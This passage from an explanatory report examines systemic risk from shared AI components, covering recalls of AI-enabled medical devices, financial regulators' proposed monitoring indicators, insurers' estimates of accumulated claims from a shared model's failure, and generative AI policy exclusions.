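Even the most detailed of these records usually describe only the finished product, not its components. If two manufacturers recall scanners because of the same faulty software library, an investigator may need both products' component lists to link the recalls.

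### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI-enabled devices in the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The table shows the causes that manufacturers gave for all but two of these events.

| Cause | Recall events | Units recalled |
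|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The 182 events may have had far fewer separate causes, because the study counts each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. If a manufacturer recalled six devices under one number because they shared a faulty part, the study would count six events, while an incident database would probably record one. Researchers who want to compare the two sources have to group the recalls by cause first.

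The study covers faults in devices that contain AI, whether or not the AI caused them, so some of the recalls had little to do with AI. A wrong prediction is unlikely to create a biochemical hazard, and even a measurement error can come from a faulty sensor. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it could miss a model that a manufacturer quietly replaced.

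About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the FDA's most common route. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices were first recalled within a year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. Hospitals may therefore benefit most from monitoring a device closely when it is new.

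Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. This is a good reason to ask for validation, although manufacturers that test their devices may also be more careful in other ways.

Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing these companies to launch products sooner. Another explanation is that they sell more units, which gives users more chances to discover a fault. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 99% of the recalled units. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use, so the higher odds could reflect either less reliable devices or wider use.

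### What financial authorities monitor

Financial regulators have gone further than most in considering how shared AI could affect a whole sector. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates their work internationally, is particularly concerned that many firms could lose an important service when one supplier fails, and that firms using similar models or data could make similar decisions at the same time.

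The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, applies the second concern to lending. If banks' models share a weakness, the banks could misjudge the same risks and lend too much to some borrowers. Some households or businesses could also lose access to services. Being unable to get credit from any bank would be the same problem as systemic rejection in hiring.

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators that authorities could use to monitor these risks. They include:

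| Question | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| How much do firms rely on outside AI? | Share of AI applications from third parties; share of third-party software that relies on AI |
| Does important work depend on it? | Registers of critical AI services; number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI |
| Do the services depend on the same suppliers? | Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers |
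| Could firms switch? | Cost and time of switching; number of competing suppliers |
| Might firms act alike? | Number of firms using each common model or source of training data; how much the models do without human approval |

The number of firms using each model would be especially useful, because published surveys usually name only the supplier. But none of these indicators measures how often firms' models make the same mistakes. A regulator could measure this directly by giving several banks the same fictional loan applications and comparing the results, much as researchers do with language models.

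Collecting even the proposed indicators is difficult. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Firms also describe the same arrangement differently. If two banks buy the same model and adapt it, one may report it as a third-party model and the other as its own. A regulator that looked only at the third-party entries would miss that both banks use the same model.

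The FSB also says there is still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. It cites some early evidence, including a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volumes, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT for its absence to affect trading, but it does not show that the tool leads them to buy or sell the same shares.

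Because real data are scarce, the Bank of England is also using simulations. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes Project Logos, which places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that such work could show when agents start to "herd", or trade in the same direction, and how to discourage it. The results will depend on the agents and market rules the researchers choose, so they can reveal possible problems but not how likely those problems are.

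The Bank of England has become more concerned about shared dependencies as AI has advanced. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that frontier AI developments are deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. It separately warns about the complex, circular financing of AI companies, so a warning about "AI-related interconnections" may concern financing rather than faulty components.

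Regulators are also setting expectations for individual firms. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026) consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. Regulation Tomorrow, a law firm's blog, reports that one of these practices covers third-party AI, including supply chain concentration and plans for keeping a business running. A firm can follow this advice for its own suppliers, but it cannot see how many competitors have chosen the same backup supplier.

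### How insurers estimate accumulation

Insurers use "accumulation" to mean many claims arising from one cause. Independent accidents average out across many customers, but the failure of a shared component can produce hundreds of claims in a day.

To estimate how much it could lose if a shared supplier failed, an insurer first works out which customers depend on that supplier. It then imagines a failure, estimates how many customers would lose money, applies the terms of their policies and adds up the claims. It can repeat the calculation with failures of different lengths and frequencies to see how much money it should hold in reserve.

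In the invented example below, an insurer covers 2,000 online shops against business interruption. Such policies commonly start to pay only after a waiting period of several hours.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted fraud-scoring model fails for 20 hours | 20-hour outage | Judgment, informed by past outages |
| 30% of the shops use it | 600 shops affected | Data, if shops know and disclose their suppliers |
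| Half of those cannot take orders without it | 300 shops closed | Mostly judgment |
| Policies pay after the first 8 hours | 12 hours of losses each | Data from the policies |
| Each shop loses £2,000 of profit an hour | £7.2 million in claims | Data from accounts, plus judgment about how many customers return later |

The total depends heavily on the judgments. If the outage lasted 40 hours, the claims would rise to £19.2 million, and if it lasted eight hours or less, there would be none. If 90% of the affected shops had to close instead of half, a 20-hour outage would cost £13 million. If half of the lost customers came back the next day to buy the same things, it would cost £3.6 million.

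An insurer can improve the estimate by asking each shop what happens when the model does not respond. Some shops may accept orders without a fraud score, which keeps them open but exposes them to fraud. Losses from that fraud would need a separate calculation, and a business interruption policy might not cover them.

An outage is also easier to model than a shared error that nobody notices. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June discussion of this difference among members of the consortium, which brings together regulators and financial firms. Members said an outage could spread problems within minutes, while correlated errors could build up gradually and become apparent only when someone compared firms. These are the views of industry members, not Bank policy, but they fit the evidence on hidden failures.

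Suppose the fraud-scoring model stays online but wrongly rejects 1% of genuine orders at all 600 shops. If each shop receives 1,000 genuine orders a day, together they lose 6,000 a day, but each loses only ten, which it could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Because no shop closes, the business-interruption policies may never pay out, and the insurer would then have no claims to learn about the fault from.

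### What AI exclusions show

Some insurers are limiting their exposure to AI through exclusions, which are policy terms that remove certain losses from cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies from January 2026.

Insurance exclusions for generative AI may divide narrow systems awkwardly. They might apply to an email sorter built on a large language model, even though it only chooses between four labels, but they would not normally apply to a conventional fraud-scoring model. Two shops could therefore suffer the same loss from a misdirected complaint but have different cover because their sorters use different kinds of model.

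Insurers exclude a risk when they do not want to cover it under that policy at the existing price, and they may do so even if the risk is small. They may lack the data to set a price, worry that one failure could lead to many claims at once, or want to sell separate cover for AI. They may also be copying competitors, since an insurer that keeps covering a risk after others stop could attract the customers most likely to claim.

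Exclusions can also make later claims data misleading. Suppose AI errors cost an insurer's customers £10 million a year, and the insurer starts excluding half of those losses. The claims records would show costs falling to £5 million, even though customers were still losing £10 million. Researchers using claims to track AI failures would need to check what the policies covered each year.

### Does concentration prove danger?

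A sceptic could object that these assessments treat a concentrated market as dangerous in itself. A supplier may have many customers because its product is the most reliable, and moving those customers to less reliable ones could increase failures. There is also little evidence so far that shared AI models have caused market-wide losses.

The FSB replies that authorities need to consider concentration together with how critical the service is and whether firms can replace it. It says these factors "do not necessarily pose systemic risks" individually, but their interaction could when a service fails. It also accepts that outside suppliers can make firms more resilient, and that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems difficult to manage.

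That answer is convincing in principle. In the earlier map of six products, the text reader contributed most to the HHI, but losing the identity checker would stop more products than losing the text reader.

Authorities have measured concentration much more often than the other two factors. According to the FSB, only a few assess how critical AI services are, and there is little evidence that any examine in depth whether firms could replace those services. These assessments also tend to rely on each firm's own opinion. A bank may reasonably consider a fraud tool unimportant because it could send customers to a competitor for a day, without knowing that its competitors use the same tool.

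Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported in 2024, but only about 5% of all reported uses were both supplied from outside and highly material. Some of that 5% would have had a ready substitute, but the published results do not show how many.

The Bank of England's conclusions are also more cautious than the objection implies. In April 2026, Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, but that the risk could increase rapidly. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter. Only 2% of firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents with broad autonomy, while 80% used agents to support decisions under human control. A few companies supply most of the sector's cloud computing,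 so the Bank would probably have reached a more alarming conclusion if it had inferred danger from concentration alone.

MPs on the Treasury Committee have criticised the Bank for the opposite reason, accusing it of taking a "wait and see" approach and calling for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the charge, pointing to the Bank's surveys, scenario analysis and work with firms. This work goes beyond waiting, but most of it describes how firms use AI or what might go wrong. It provides less evidence about whether firms could cope if a shared supplier failed.

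Joint exercises could provide that evidence. Members of the AI Consortium suggested wargaming, in which participants work through a simulated failure, and noted that testing for contagion might need several firms at once. For example, ten banks could disconnect the same supplier from their test systems on the same day and record which services stopped, how long the alternatives took to start and whether the backup supplier could handle all ten.
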